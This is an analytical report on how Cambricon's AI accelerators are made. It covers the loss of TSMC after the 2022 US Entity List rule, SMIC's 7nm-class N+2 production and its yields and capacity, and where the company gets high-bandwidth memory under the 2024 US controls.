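# How Cambricon's AI chips are made: TSMC, SMIC and high-bandwidth memory after the US Entity List

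## How were Cambricon's chips made before December 2022, and what did the US listing cut off?

Cambricon Technologies (寒武纪) is a Beijing company that designs AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Chen Tianshi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, founded it in 2016, and its shares trade in Shanghai. Its chips are called Siyuan, or MLU in English. In 2022 Cambricon estimated that its share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips was below 10 percent and Nvidia's was above 90 percent.

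Cambricon is a fabless chip company, meaning it owns no factory and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test the chips it designs. Until December 2022 the most important of those firms were Taiwanese and American. On 16 December that year the US government put Cambricon on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying listed organisations with goods covered by US export rules without a licence.

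### From a design to a card in a server

Days before the listing, Cambricon filed a prospectus for a share sale, *2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2022), which describes its supply chain and names the main suppliers. The production of the Siyuan 290, a product for training AI models, shows what each supplier did.

Cambricon's engineers first decide on the chip's architecture, write the circuit in a hardware description language, and convert that into a list of logic elements and the connections between them. Then they place the elements and route the wires to produce a layout, the full drawing of the chip. For this they need electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP, so that they don't have to draw every part themselves. Cambricon bought the software and IP mainly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys and the British firm Arm. In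 its first round of answers about the share sale, Cambricon (2022) told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that getting a chip from design to its first manufacture takes two to three years and several hundred million yuan.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Cambricon mainly used TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. A foundry uses ultraviolet light to print the layout, layer by layer, onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Most of the printing machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer lines in one exposure. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it export them to China. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name in nanometres, such as 16nm or 7nm. A smaller number means denser and usually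 more efficient circuits.

A wafer holds many copies of the chip, which are cut apart into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Because Cambricon buys whole wafers, a low yield makes each good die more expensive.

After the wafer is tested, a packaging firm cuts it into dies, mounts them on a base with electrical contacts, and tests the finished chips. Cambricon mainly used ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States for this work. A conventional package holds a single die, with its memory elsewhere on the circuit board. Advanced packaging connects several dies, or a processor and its memory, close together in one package. This matters for AI because the processor is often idle until data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically beside the processor, reduces that idle time.

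Finally, a contract manufacturer mounts the chip on a card with its other components, and a server maker installs the card in a server. For most of Cambricon's chips, those components include ordinary memory (DRAM), which Cambricon bought from foreign makers. In its second round of answers to the exchange, Cambricon (2022) said that when supply was tight, it could take up to 12 months from booking factory capacity to receiving finished training chips.

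### The five chips of the TSMC years

Cambricon released five chips between 2018 and 2021. Four were for data centres, and the fifth, the 220, was for small devices near the source of the data, such as network gateways.

| Chip | Released | Volume shipments | Node | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 100 | 2018 | 2019 | 16nm | Conventional | DRAM on the card |
| Siyuan 270 | 2019 | 2019 | 16nm | Conventional | DRAM on the card |
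| Siyuan 220 | 2019 | 2021 | 16nm | Conventional, small format | LPDDR (low-power DRAM) |
| Siyuan 290 | 2020 | 2021 | 7nm | CoWoS | 32GB of HBM2, per TrendForce |
| Siyuan 370 | 2021 | 2022 | 7nm | Two dies in one package | DRAM on the card |

Outside accounts differ on which process nodes Cambricon used. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, says the 290 was made on TSMC's 7nm node. In December 2022, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, described Cambricon as a 16nm customer of TSMC that had developed a 7nm chip, which suggests that 7nm production had not yet begun.

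Cambricon's answers to the exchange establish which process node each chip used. The exchange had asked why the company booked the development costs of some projects as assets and not those of others. To show which projects had been technically risky, Cambricon listed what each chip had used for the first time. The 100 was its first volume product at 16nm, and the 270 and 220 reused that node. The 290 was its first chip at 7nm, and the later 370 also used that node.

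So TrendForce is right about the 290, and the DIGITIMES description was about two years out of date, as the sales figures in the same document show. The two 7nm chips brought in 23 percent of Cambricon's revenue from chips and software in 2020, 61 percent in 2021 and 83 percent in the first nine months of 2022 (208 million of 249 million yuan).

The link between TSMC and the 290 is an inference, because Cambricon names TSMC in its prospectus as its main source of wafers but does not say which foundry made which chip. The 290's packaging also points to TSMC. It uses CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a TSMC technology that places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The 290 therefore probably depended on TSMC for both the die and the package, so Cambricon would have had to replace the packaging as well as the foundry.

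Cambricon split the 370's processor into two dies, or chiplets, and joined them in one package. A defect then spoils less silicon, so more of each wafer is usable.

### The rule of 16 December 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the listing in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). The rule added 36 organisations, ten of them with Cambricon in their names. These were the parent company and subsidiaries in Hong Kong, Shanghai, Suzhou, Kunshan, Xi'an, Anhui province and Xiong'an, plus two in Nanjing, one of which develops chips for cars. BIS named each one because a listing did not then automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so an unlisted subsidiary could have kept placing orders.

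BIS gave the same reasons for listing the ten Cambricon companies and eleven other organisations. The eleven included the institute where Chen had worked and several units of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics firm. According to BIS, all 21 had obtained or tried to obtain American goods to help China modernise its armed forces, and all were, or had close ties to, government organisations that support the Chinese military and defence industry. BIS offered no separate evidence about Cambricon, so it is unclear which of the company's purchases, if any, it had in mind. Its description of the group as major developers, manufacturers and sellers of AI chips is also imprecise, since Cambricon does not manufacture chips.

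A supplier needs a licence to supply Cambricon with any item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement has no performance threshold, so it covers parts for the modest 220 as well as parts for training chips.

By itself, this would not obviously have stopped TSMC. US export rules ordinarily cover goods in or from the United States, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. A wafer that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan to a Chinese design may be neither. What closed the gap is a small "4" beside each Cambricon entry. This footnote applies a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The provision is section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations, and it applies when an item meets two conditions:

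1. **How it was made.** The item is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such American technology or software.
2. **Whom it is for.** The supplier knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, for instance as buyer or end user, or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders.

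A 7nm wafer that Cambricon orders from TSMC meets both conditions. TSMC's factories use machines from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which satisfies the first, and Cambricon's order satisfies the second. TSMC now needs a US government licence to supply the wafer, and even to send it to a packaging firm in Taiwan, because the regulations also cover transfers within a foreign country. Chips made on an older node such as 16nm need a licence too, because those production lines also use American machines.

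BIS attached footnote 4 to only some of the companies in the notice. It listed Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips, with the same presumption of denial but without the footnote, so foreign factories with American tools could still supply that company with goods they could no longer supply to Cambricon.

The rule applied to the rest of the supply chain in different ways. Cadence and Synopsys sell American software, so they needed licences whether or not the footnote applied. The packaging lines of ASE and Amkor and the factories of the foreign DRAM makers were covered for the same reason as TSMC, because they also rely on American equipment. Whether Arm needed a licence depended on how much of a given design was American. The listing restricted memory sales to Cambricon, but the US did not control HBM sales to China as a whole until December 2024.

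### What the rule left open

The Entity List restricts what a company receives, so the rule did not stop Cambricon from designing or selling chips, or its customers in China from buying them. Suppliers could still apply for licences, though they were unlikely to get them. Goods already aboard a carrier on 16 December under an actual order could still be delivered.

That last exemption helped Cambricon little, because its orders took up to a year to fill. Most of the chips it had on order would have been in production or waiting to be made, not already on a ship or plane.

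Cambricon had been buying ahead since 2021 because of the worldwide chip shortage. According to its first round of answers, it held inventory that had cost 493 million yuan at the end of September 2022. Only 11 million of this was unprocessed wafers. DRAM for its data-centre cards accounted for 82 million, up from 29 million nine months earlier. The company said that this memory came from foreign makers, was expensive and took a long time to schedule. Some of the remaining inventory was close to worthless, including 270s and 100s at the end of their sales life and 220s that a large customer had not ordered as expected.

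The useful part of Cambricon's inventory was the 370. Finished and unfinished 370 chips had cost the company about 113 million yuan, while sales of the 370 in the first nine months of 2022 were 117 million yuan. Since Cambricon sells well above cost, this stock was probably enough for more than nine months at the 2022 rate, provided the unfinished chips left the factories in time. The company also planned to spend another 519 million yuan stocking up on its training chips over the following one to two years, but little of that money can have reached TSMC before the rule took effect.

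The listing mainly hurt chips that were still in development. By late 2022 Cambricon was developing a second training chip, with a new CoWoS design that could hold more memory, and a fourth data-centre chip for running models. In October it had received samples of a 12nm chip for small devices from the foundry. It planned to use the share sale to provide most of the 950 million yuan for a further chip at 5nm, a node that no Chinese foundry then offered in volume. Each chip was designed for a particular manufacturing process. Moving a finished layout to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design, because every foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the features can be.

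Cambricon had warned of such a loss in its prospectus. It wrote that some suppliers' products were scarce or available from no one else, and that it could not switch suppliers quickly at low cost. If friction between China and the United States worsened, foundries and vendors of design software and licensed designs might cut production or support. Cambricon said this would considerably affect its new products, its move to newer nodes and its supply chain. The prospectus does not mention the Entity List. It describes purchases as relatively concentrated but does not give any supplier's share.

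Cambricon's remedy in the prospectus was to spread orders across several foundries, "domestic and foreign", at what it called stable nodes, meaning 7nm and older. After 16 December 2022, a foreign foundry using American machines needed a licence to fill those orders. As written, the rule also applied to Chinese foundries, because section 734.9(e)(2) covers any plant outside the United States. Cambricon later reportedly moved to the Chinese foundry SMIC, which also uses American machines, so the wording of the rule still covered its chips.

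## Can SMIC make enough of Cambricon's chips?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry. Analysts believe it makes Cambricon's current chips on N+2, its 7nm-class process. SMIC has many times the capacity that Cambricon's orders would fill, according to published estimates. Neither company discloses how much of that capacity Cambricon gets, and the number of working chips per wafer is also uncertain.

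### From the listing to the Siyuan 590

Almost no public information exists about who made Cambricon's chips between December 2022 and the third quarter of 2024, but the company's accounts give a few hints. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2025 annual report) lists revenue of 709 million yuan in 2023 and 1.17 billion in 2024, so sales did not stop. The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon produced about 25,000 chips and cards in 2024 and sold about 39,000, so it was still selling from stock. These counts are a rough guide because they mix data-centre cards with small chips such as the 220. By the end of 2024, Cambricon's inventory had a book value of 1.77 billion yuan, more than three times the cost of its inventory in September 2022. The company was therefore buying on a large scale again, though it may have been buying memory as much as wafers.

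TrendForce estimates in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that SMIC makes the Siyuan 590 on N+2, and says the chip reportedly entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024, at most 22 months after the listing. Cambricon needs two to three years to get a chip from design to first manufacture, so it had probably started on the 590 before the listing. The 590 may be a reworked version of the training chip that Cambricon was developing with CoWoS packaging in late 2022, but no source confirms this.

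TrendForce puts the 590's performance only about 15 to 20 percent above that of the 290, a chip from 2020. Both chips are 7nm-class, so the 590 lacked the newer process node that usually provides much of a new accelerator's gain. SMIC is said to have copied its process from TSMC's first 7nm generation, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TrendForce attributes the 590's gain to more advanced HBM and additional computing units. Without denser circuits, those units take up more silicon, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

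In its annual report, Cambricon does not name SMIC when describing its business model, supply risks or main suppliers. It says only that the Entity List threatens the stability of its supply and that changing suppliers would cost money. In 2025, 55 percent of its purchases, worth 4.2 billion yuan, came from one unnamed supplier, which may be the foundry or a memory supplier. Cambricon says it left out information that could harm the company or related parties if published.

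The evidence that SMIC makes the chips therefore comes from the press and analysts. Invezz's *Chinese firm reportedly planning to triple output to fill Nvidia-sized gap* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Cambricon's planned increase in output relied heavily on N+2. SMIC is also plausible by elimination, because TSMC would need a US licence and SMIC was the only Chinese foundry known to make 7nm-class chips in volume until 2026.

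### How N+2 makes 7nm-class circuits without EUV

To print one layer of a chip, a lithography machine shines light through a mask carrying the layer's pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The foundry then develops the coating and etches the pattern into the wafer. The light's wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. The DUV light used for N+2 has a wavelength of 193nm, and a single exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80nm at best. The tightest wiring on a 7nm-class chip repeats about every 40nm. ("7nm" is a label, and no part of the chip need measure 7nm.)

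SMIC gets around this with multi-patterning. It splits the pattern for a dense layer between two or more masks, prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the next set in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7nm chips without EUV, so the method works, but it has two drawbacks.

Each extra pass takes time on the lithography machine and on the equipment for coating, etching and inspection, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers a month. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 article by a pseudonymous contributor, says that SMIC takes two to three times as long as TSMC to make a wafer, at a 40 to 50 percent higher cost. It gives no source for either figure.

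The extra passes also lower yield. Each one is another chance for a stray particle to land on the wafer, and the new lines must fall exactly between the old ones, or wires can touch or fail to connect. According to heise, ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align patterns more accurately than 1.5nm, while its best machines now achieve less than 1nm.

### What a yield of 20 percent means

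In December 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the yield of Cambricon's chips was about 20 percent, meaning four out of five dies fail. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* applies the figure to the 590 and 690, while Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* applies it to Cambricon's largest dies. Both articles relay the same Bloomberg report, so they do not corroborate each other.

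TrendForce gives a similar yield, about 20 percent, for N+3 and N+4, SMIC's successors to N+2, which need even more patterning steps. It describes N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, which suggests that 20 percent is too low for N+2. The two figures are compatible, however, if they refer to dies of different sizes, because yield also depends on die size.

The number of working chips per wafer depends heavily on die size. Neither company has published the 590's dimensions, so this example assumes one die per chip and a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 88 such dies, but only about 64 whole ones fit because the wafer is round. At a yield of 20 percent, about 13 of those would work.

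Bloomberg's sources said Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up to 300,000 of them 590s and 690s. At 13 good dies per wafer, 300,000 chips would take about 1,900 wafers a month. If all 500,000 used dies of this size, they would take about 3,200. Cambricon produced 127,673 chips and cards in 2025, which on the same assumptions would have taken about 820 wafers a month.

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

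yield = exp(−area × defect density)

For an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die, a yield of 20 percent implies about 0.2 defects per cm². At the same defect density, a die of half the size would yield about 45 percent. Cambricon could then build each chip from two smaller dies:

| | One 800 mm² die per chip | Two 400 mm² dies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | 64 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 45% |
| Good dies per wafer | 13 | 64 |
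| Chips per wafer | 13 | 32 |
| Wafers a month for 300,000 chips a year | 1,900 | 780 |
| Wafers a month for 500,000 chips a year | 3,200 | 1,300 |

The two-die design gives about two and a half times as many chips per wafer if Cambricon tests the dies before joining them and loses none in packaging. Cambricon used this approach in the 370. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the analysis firm TechInsights, describes the same route for China's AI chip designers, with smaller dies and advanced packaging bringing reasonable yields and large volumes.

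The model also explains why reports of SMIC's yield differ so much. The TMTPost article puts the N+2 yield in 2025 at just over 50 percent. At 0.2 defects per cm², a die of about 345 mm² would have that yield, so SMIC could average 50 percent across its customers and still get only 20 percent on a very large accelerator. Tom's Hardware's comparison with TSMC's yields of over 60 percent in 2nm test runs shows little, because it does not give the size of the dies.

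The model counts every chip with a defect as a failure, but some can still be sold as slower products. An accelerator contains many identical computing units, and its designers can switch off a faulty one. It is unclear whether the 20 percent includes these slower chips. If it does, SMIC's defect density is higher than 0.2 per cm².

### Is SMIC's capacity the obstacle?

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). The firm called the estimate conservative.

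On that estimate, Cambricon's needs look small. Making 300,000 chips would take 1,900 wafers a month, about 4 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025. Making 500,000 would take 3,200 a month, about 5 percent of the capacity in 2026, or about 11 percent even if each chip needed two 800 mm² dies. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and that memory would limit output instead.

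TrendForce took the opposite view three months later. It said SMIC had little room to expand, and Cambricon would struggle to carry out a large increase until SMIC made a breakthrough in both capacity and yield.

Both could be right, because Patel and colleagues estimated what SMIC could make for all its customers, while TrendForce looked at what Cambricon could get. TrendForce lists six other Chinese designers that rely on N+2 for their high-end products: Huawei's HiSilicon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX. Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis*, from December 2026, ranks Cambricon third in China by accelerator sales volume in 2025, with 7 percent of the market, behind Huawei and T-Head.

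Accelerators also compete with phone processors for SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly low share of that capacity because smaller mobile chips made better business sense. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. In the yield model, the defect density that leaves only 20 percent of 800 mm² dies working leaves about 82 percent working at 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor. SMIC could still favour accelerators for political reasons or charge more for their wafers, but it would scrap far more of each wafer it moved from phones to accelerators.

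Huawei's demand was also likely to grow in 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and these would run out by about mid-2026. Huawei would then need Chinese factories to make all its new dies, just as Cambricon was asking for more wafers.

In July, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

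The TMTPost article reports that Huawei gets 15,000 N+2 wafers a month, or 43 percent, under a five-year contract, and that Cambricon gets 3,000 to 4,000, or 9 to 11 percent. Cambricon's allocation is close to the 3,200 wafers a month that the worked example requires for 500,000 chips, which is also the article's ceiling for Cambricon's annual output. The match may mean little, though, since the allocation could have been calculated backwards from Bloomberg's figure.

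Other numbers in the article are inconsistent. Its percentages imply a total of about 35,000 wafers a month, half the 70,000 it gives as SMIC's target for the end of 2026. It also equates 70,000 wafers a month with 2.6 million AI chips a year, or only about three chips per wafer. It says Cambricon has another 30,000 wafers a month on an unspecified "7nm+" process, which at 13 chips per wafer would be enough for more than 30 times Cambricon's 2025 output.

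Other evidence suggests that Cambricon has been short of supplies, but does not show whether it lacked wafers, memory or packaging. In 2026 TrendForce relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Leiphone that Cambricon's supply chain was disrupted late in 2025. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), citing the business publication Caixin, mentions supply constraints as well as growing competition.

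### Equipment and packaging

Estimates of capacity assume that SMIC can get machines and keep them running. TrendForce says that import restrictions on critical equipment and spare parts limit SMIC's expansion, and that replacing foreign tools and components with Chinese ones has made production less stable. Patel and colleagues were more optimistic, pointing out that SMIC had stockpiled tools before new controls took effect and that some of its factories could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, which can make 7nm-class chips.

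SMIC's own statements in 2026 support some of TrendForce's caution. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reported that some of SMIC's equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive. A machine ordered in November 2026 with that delivery time would arrive too late to help before 2029. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its existing capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), and *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) described its capacity as close to fully used in the third. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027.

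However, these figures cover the whole company, including the many chips SMIC makes on older nodes. The AI-related products Zhao singled out were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which go into AI servers but are not accelerators. SMIC's results are therefore weak evidence of how busy the N+2 lines are.

A good die still needs packaging before Cambricon can sell it. According to Tom's Hardware, China cannot yet match CoWoS, the TSMC packaging technology that Cambricon used for the 290, so Cambricon has to design its chips around what Chinese packaging firms can do. Building a chip from two smaller dies improves yield at the foundry but makes the chip depend more on packaging, which weakens the case for smaller dies. A failed package also wastes the good dies inside it and, in a training chip, expensive memory. In its annual report, Cambricon lists advanced packaging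 for large AI models among its development plans.

### Could other factories help?

Huawei's own factories could free capacity at SMIC for other customers, including Cambricon. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that a group of factories they believed Huawei owned and operated might together produce more than SMIC by 2026. The commentary of July 2026 shows little sign of freed capacity at SMIC. Huawei still has by far the largest reported share of N+2 capacity, and other designers are still competing for the rest.

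A second possibility is Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. Reuters reported in 2026 that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing to make 7nm chips in Shanghai. Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, according to the Reuters story, carried by Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. Chinese equipment makers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, supported Huali. Three people told Reuters that Huawei was working with Hua Hong on the technology, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*.

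A few thousand wafers a month is tiny compared with SMIC's estimated capacity, but it is about what Cambricon would need for 500,000 chips. Cambricon is unlikely to get those wafers soon. The reports name Biren as the first designer to use the line and do not mention Cambricon, and a new line usually starts with a lower yield than an established one. Cambricon would also have to adapt its layouts to Huali's process, which would be easier if Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process, as heise considers plausible. In the near term, Cambricon would gain mainly if Biren or Huawei placed orders with Hua Hong that would otherwise have gone to SMIC.

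## Where does Cambricon's high-bandwidth memory come from?

Cambricon's HBM suppliers are not publicly known. Its HBM most likely comes from foreign stacks that reached China before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and from foreign stacks that Chinese firms have since bought on the grey market. In September 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was reportedly producing its newest HBM only in small quantities while Cambricon tested it.

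### Why AI accelerators need HBM

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, a stage called decode, and has to read the weights from memory again for each token.

Suppose the weights take up 100GB and the chip serves one user. With a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), reading them takes 25 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most 40 tokens a second. At 1.6 TB/s the limit is 16, however fast the chip does arithmetic. When the chip serves many users together, each read of the weights can produce a token for every user, but the chip must also read separate stored data for each conversation.

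HBM gets its bandwidth from a very large number of short wires. The research group Epoch AI describes the main steps in making it. A memory maker etches deep vertical holes through a DRAM wafer, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer down to tens of micrometres and cuts it into dies. It then stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve high, and joins them with tiny solder bumps. A packaging firm mounts the stacks on an interposer, the silicon wiring layer used in CoWoS. The interposer carries thousands of signals at once, while ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board has far fewer connections.

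The main alternatives to HBM are LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones, and GDDR, which graphics cards use. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called both unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning, and for running models on a large scale. Huawei has since found a use for slower memory in its Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses something close to LPDDR. The chip has the same 128GB of memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth, and Huawei sells it for prefill, which involves more arithmetic for each byte read than decode. A designer short of HBM can still make a chip for prefill, but its customers will want faster memory for decode.

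### Which Cambricon chips use HBM?

Of Cambricon's older data-centre chips, only the 290 used HBM. TrendForce's account of the 590 implies that it does too.

The brokerage Guohai Securities put the 690's memory at 196GB of HBM3 in an August 2026 research note, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. The correct figure is probably 192GB, which would be eight stacks of 24GB. HBM3 stacks usually hold 16GB or 24GB, and 196 is not a multiple of either.

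The generation matters because a processor's memory interface is designed for particular types of memory stack. Epoch AI notes that the older HBM2E in China's stockpile does not fit Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If Guohai is right about the 690, that chip cannot use HBM2E either, and Cambricon needs HBM3 or something compatible with it.

### The US controls of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions. BIS wrote that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow China's attempts to make such chips itself.

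The rule requires a licence to send HBM to China if the memory exceeds this threshold:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package > 2 GB/s per mm²

BIS based the control on density so that a designer could not avoid it by using more stacks of a smaller size. A foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The rule covers HBM only as a separate product. Once a packaging firm has joined the memory to a processor, the controls on the finished chip apply instead.

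BIS presumes denial when the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and presumes approval for the Chinese operations of most foreign companies. It also created an exception for what its notice to exporters, Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), calls "certain less advanced HBM units". These must have a density below 3.3 GB/s per mm², and several conditions apply:

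- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, and no Chinese parent.
- The seller must deal directly with the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site, without distributors.
- The finished chip must generally stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips.
- A packaging firm from outside the United States and allied countries must return the finished chips to the seller, who checks that the number of stacks matches. The seller must resolve any discrepancy above 1 percent or report it to BIS.

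BIS set the rule's threshold as a density and wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Secondary accounts disagree about which generations the rule covers. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the threshold as HBM2. Patel and colleagues wrote that the controls applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E, while *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) included HBM2E itself.

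The exception probably explains much of the confusion. For a stack of 100 mm², roughly the size of these products, the control starts above 200 GB/s and the exception ends at 330 GB/s. HBM2 stacks typically deliver about 250 to 300 GB/s, and HBM2E stacks more than 400 GB/s. So HBM2 is controlled, but some sellers can use the exception for it. HBM2E and later generations always need a licence.

None of this helps Cambricon, since companies on the Entity List cannot ordinarily use licence exceptions. The new rule also changed little about direct sales to Cambricon, which the Entity List already restricted. It had more effect on Chinese companies that were not on the list, which Samsung could still sell HBM to until the end of 2024.

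### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date, by their estimate. They explained that Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators, and that officials and the press had signalled the controls months in advance.

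This account is mainly about Huawei. Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung's Chinese customers passed stacks on to Huawei, and that the total was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each. Cambricon's share is not public. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, roughly in line with its share of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. That would leave 2.6 million stacks for all other Chinese buyers combined, enough for 325,000 chips at eight stacks each.

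Even a large share of the Samsung stockpile would not necessarily have helped Cambricon with its newest product. Epoch AI says the stockpile was largely HBM2E in stacks of eight dies. Cambricon may have been able to use such stacks in the 590, but probably not in a 690 designed for HBM3.

### Did memory become the limit?

Patel and colleagues argued that memory was becoming Huawei's bottleneck. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910B, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends in total because it lacked the memory. They also pointed to trade talks in which Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

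They predicted that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Without new foreign supplies, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. CXMT would produce about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million Ascends, and close to what Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The breakdown, however, largely supports the argument about memory:

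| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only half of these chips, or 750,000, use HBM. That is fewer than the total number of Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025. Their forecast for 2026 was too low mainly because Huawei released a chip that did not need HBM. The stockpile of foreign HBM also lasted longer than they expected, and Epoch AI now expects it to run out in 2026.

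The two estimates for chips with Chinese HBM are almost identical partly by coincidence. Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four stacks, while the 910C needs eight, so the 240,000 chips in its estimate contain fewer than 1 million stacks. The estimates are also not independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

Cambricon could in principle follow Huawei and sell a chip with slower memory, as it did with its 370, but that would not help it make more 690s.

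### Grey-market memory and higher prices

On 10 September 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the December 2024 controls. Its anonymous sources said this memory typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. Two of them said Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its 690 chip by 20 to 30 percent in two months. Huawei, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised prices.

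Cambricon did not respond to Reuters. On the day of the report, its securities office told Chinese journalists that the company had never issued such a price notice and that investors should not believe market rumours. According to 观察者网, the company gave a similar reply to 21st Century Business Herald and added that it could not predict its future prices. Cambricon denied making a public announcement, whereas Reuters had described private quotes for a chip that the company had not formally launched, so both accounts could be true.

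The price rises are only moderate evidence of an HBM shortage. Huawei's 950PR also became about 30 percent more expensive in 2026, although it probably contains no HBM. Strong demand could explain part of that increase, and ordinary DRAM had also become far more expensive. CXMT sells almost no HBM, but according to Wang and colleagues its average selling price rose 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 68 percent in the fourth and 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, more than quadrupling in total.

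Cambricon's statements are consistent with a memory shortage but don't confirm one. In a mid-2026 warning to investors about its share price, the company mentioned scarce upstream supplies and rising purchase prices for semiconductor materials in general. In October, Chen said the company had built up a strategic stock of raw materials, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026). He did not say whether it included HBM.

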